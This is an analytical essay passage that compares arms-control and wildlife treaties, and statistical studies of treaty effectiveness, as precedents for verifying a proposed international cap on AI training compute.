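In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Each country sent inspectors to the other's missile bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's factories.

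The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented this, because inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looks at three types of nuclear agreement and finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. The stronger systems may also have had failures that nobody has detected, as the whaling quotas looked more successful before the Soviet records came to light.

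Two features made the INF Treaty easier to enforce than a compute cap would be. It banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one would prove a violation, whereas AI chips would remain legal under a cap. Each side also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A model trained on a few thousand hidden chips might give its owner a much larger advantage.

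Other arms treaties have had weaker checks. Baker and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that countries have notoriously violated it. Biological research is a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none had taken place as of 2021. The draft compute treaty also includes challenge inspections. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a major power accused of making chemical weapons would let inspectors in.

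### How the cases compare

The scores below are rough judgments. The last row describes a cap between the United States and China under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Agreement | Rivalry | Visibility of breaches | Gain from a breach | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland fisheries, 1908 | Low | Medium | Medium | None in practice | Congress never carried it out |
| Fur seals, 1911 | Medium | High | Medium | Naval patrols and marked skins | Seals recovered |
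| US–Canadian birds, 1916 | Low | Medium; higher where birds were on sale | Low | None between governments | Open trade ended and some species recovered |
| Whaling, 1946 | Medium | Low | Medium | National inspectors, later joined by foreign observers | Massive cheating and several population crashes |
| US–Soviet birds, 1976 | High | Low | Low | None | Took effect; benefit to birds unclear |
| INF missiles, 1987 | High | Medium | Medium | Foreign inspectors until 2001 | Missiles destroyed; United States left in 2019 |
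| Compute cap (proposed) | High | High for large sites, low for small clusters | Possibly very high | Foreign inspectors | Unknown |

None of the past agreements combined intense rivalry with breaches that were hard to detect and very valuable. The INF Treaty comes closest on rivalry, and the whaling limits come closest on hidden breaches. Even if each of the four conditions could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and the six cases can cover at most six.

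Other influences also changed from case to case. The INF Treaty worked while Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with the West, so its inspections may have contributed less to its success than they seem to have. The conclusions also depend on which cases are included. If the Biological Weapons Convention replaced the INF Treaty in the table, a reader could conclude that rivals do not keep arms agreements.

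### Statistical studies of treaties

A larger sample should reduce this problem. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the first statistical synthesis of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

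The studies measured very different outcomes, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 10 percent with a standard error of 5 percentage points and an effect of 1 percent with a standard error of half a point both give a z of 2, so the method measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is.

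Treaties on trade and finance had consistently positive effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these less successful treaties, only enforcement, meaning a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority could impose, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no such association for oversight, transparency or complaint procedures. Treaties negotiated by about five or fewer countries also seemed to do better.

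The finding on oversight seems to weaken the case for a compute cap that depends on inspections. But governments may send inspectors mainly where they expect cheating, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. Inspections may also achieve little unless a penalty follows, as happened with whaling. The study covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the 1916 Convention and would exclude an agreement between only the United States and China.

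It is also hard to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons countries joined. Suppose ten countries were going to cut pollution anyway and all signed a treaty, while ten others did neither. Comparing the two groups would make the treaty appear to have caused the cuts. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how often this kind of problem produces false results. Using 94 statistical models from 16 earlier studies, they found that membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, GATT, appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34 percent of outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to it. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual standard of significance.

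That warning came before Hoffman's study, but it applies to the study's most favourable results. Two of the largest benefits that Poirier and Hoffman report are reductions in child labour and easier migration after countries joined GATT, a trade agreement. Trade might have caused both, or whatever made those countries ready to join might have caused them.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries already willing to comply and still change what they do. The bird treaty probably did both. The two governments already wanted to protect birds, and the treaty let Congress impose rules that lower courts had blocked.

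### The precedents that AI researchers use

Researchers who propose limits on AI have mostly looked to arms control for precedents. Baker and colleagues discuss treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a country's declarations are correct and complete. Amodei draws on missile treaties, and Finke draws on arms control and environmental agreements. None of them uses the 1916 Convention as a precedent, and no other published proposal for limiting compute appears to cite it.

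Arms control is a sensible place to look for ways to check on a rival. The wildlife treaties are more useful for problems outside the inspected site, such as how to compensate countries that give something up, keep illegal goods off the market, and deal with countries that have not joined. The seal treaty addressed all three.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, whose author did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, ends with "qualified optimism" about verifying AI agreements. That optimism depends on governments preparing in advance. It is mainly about AI development that uses very large amounts of computation, so it would apply better to Aguirre's proposed cap than to the draft treaty's much lower one.
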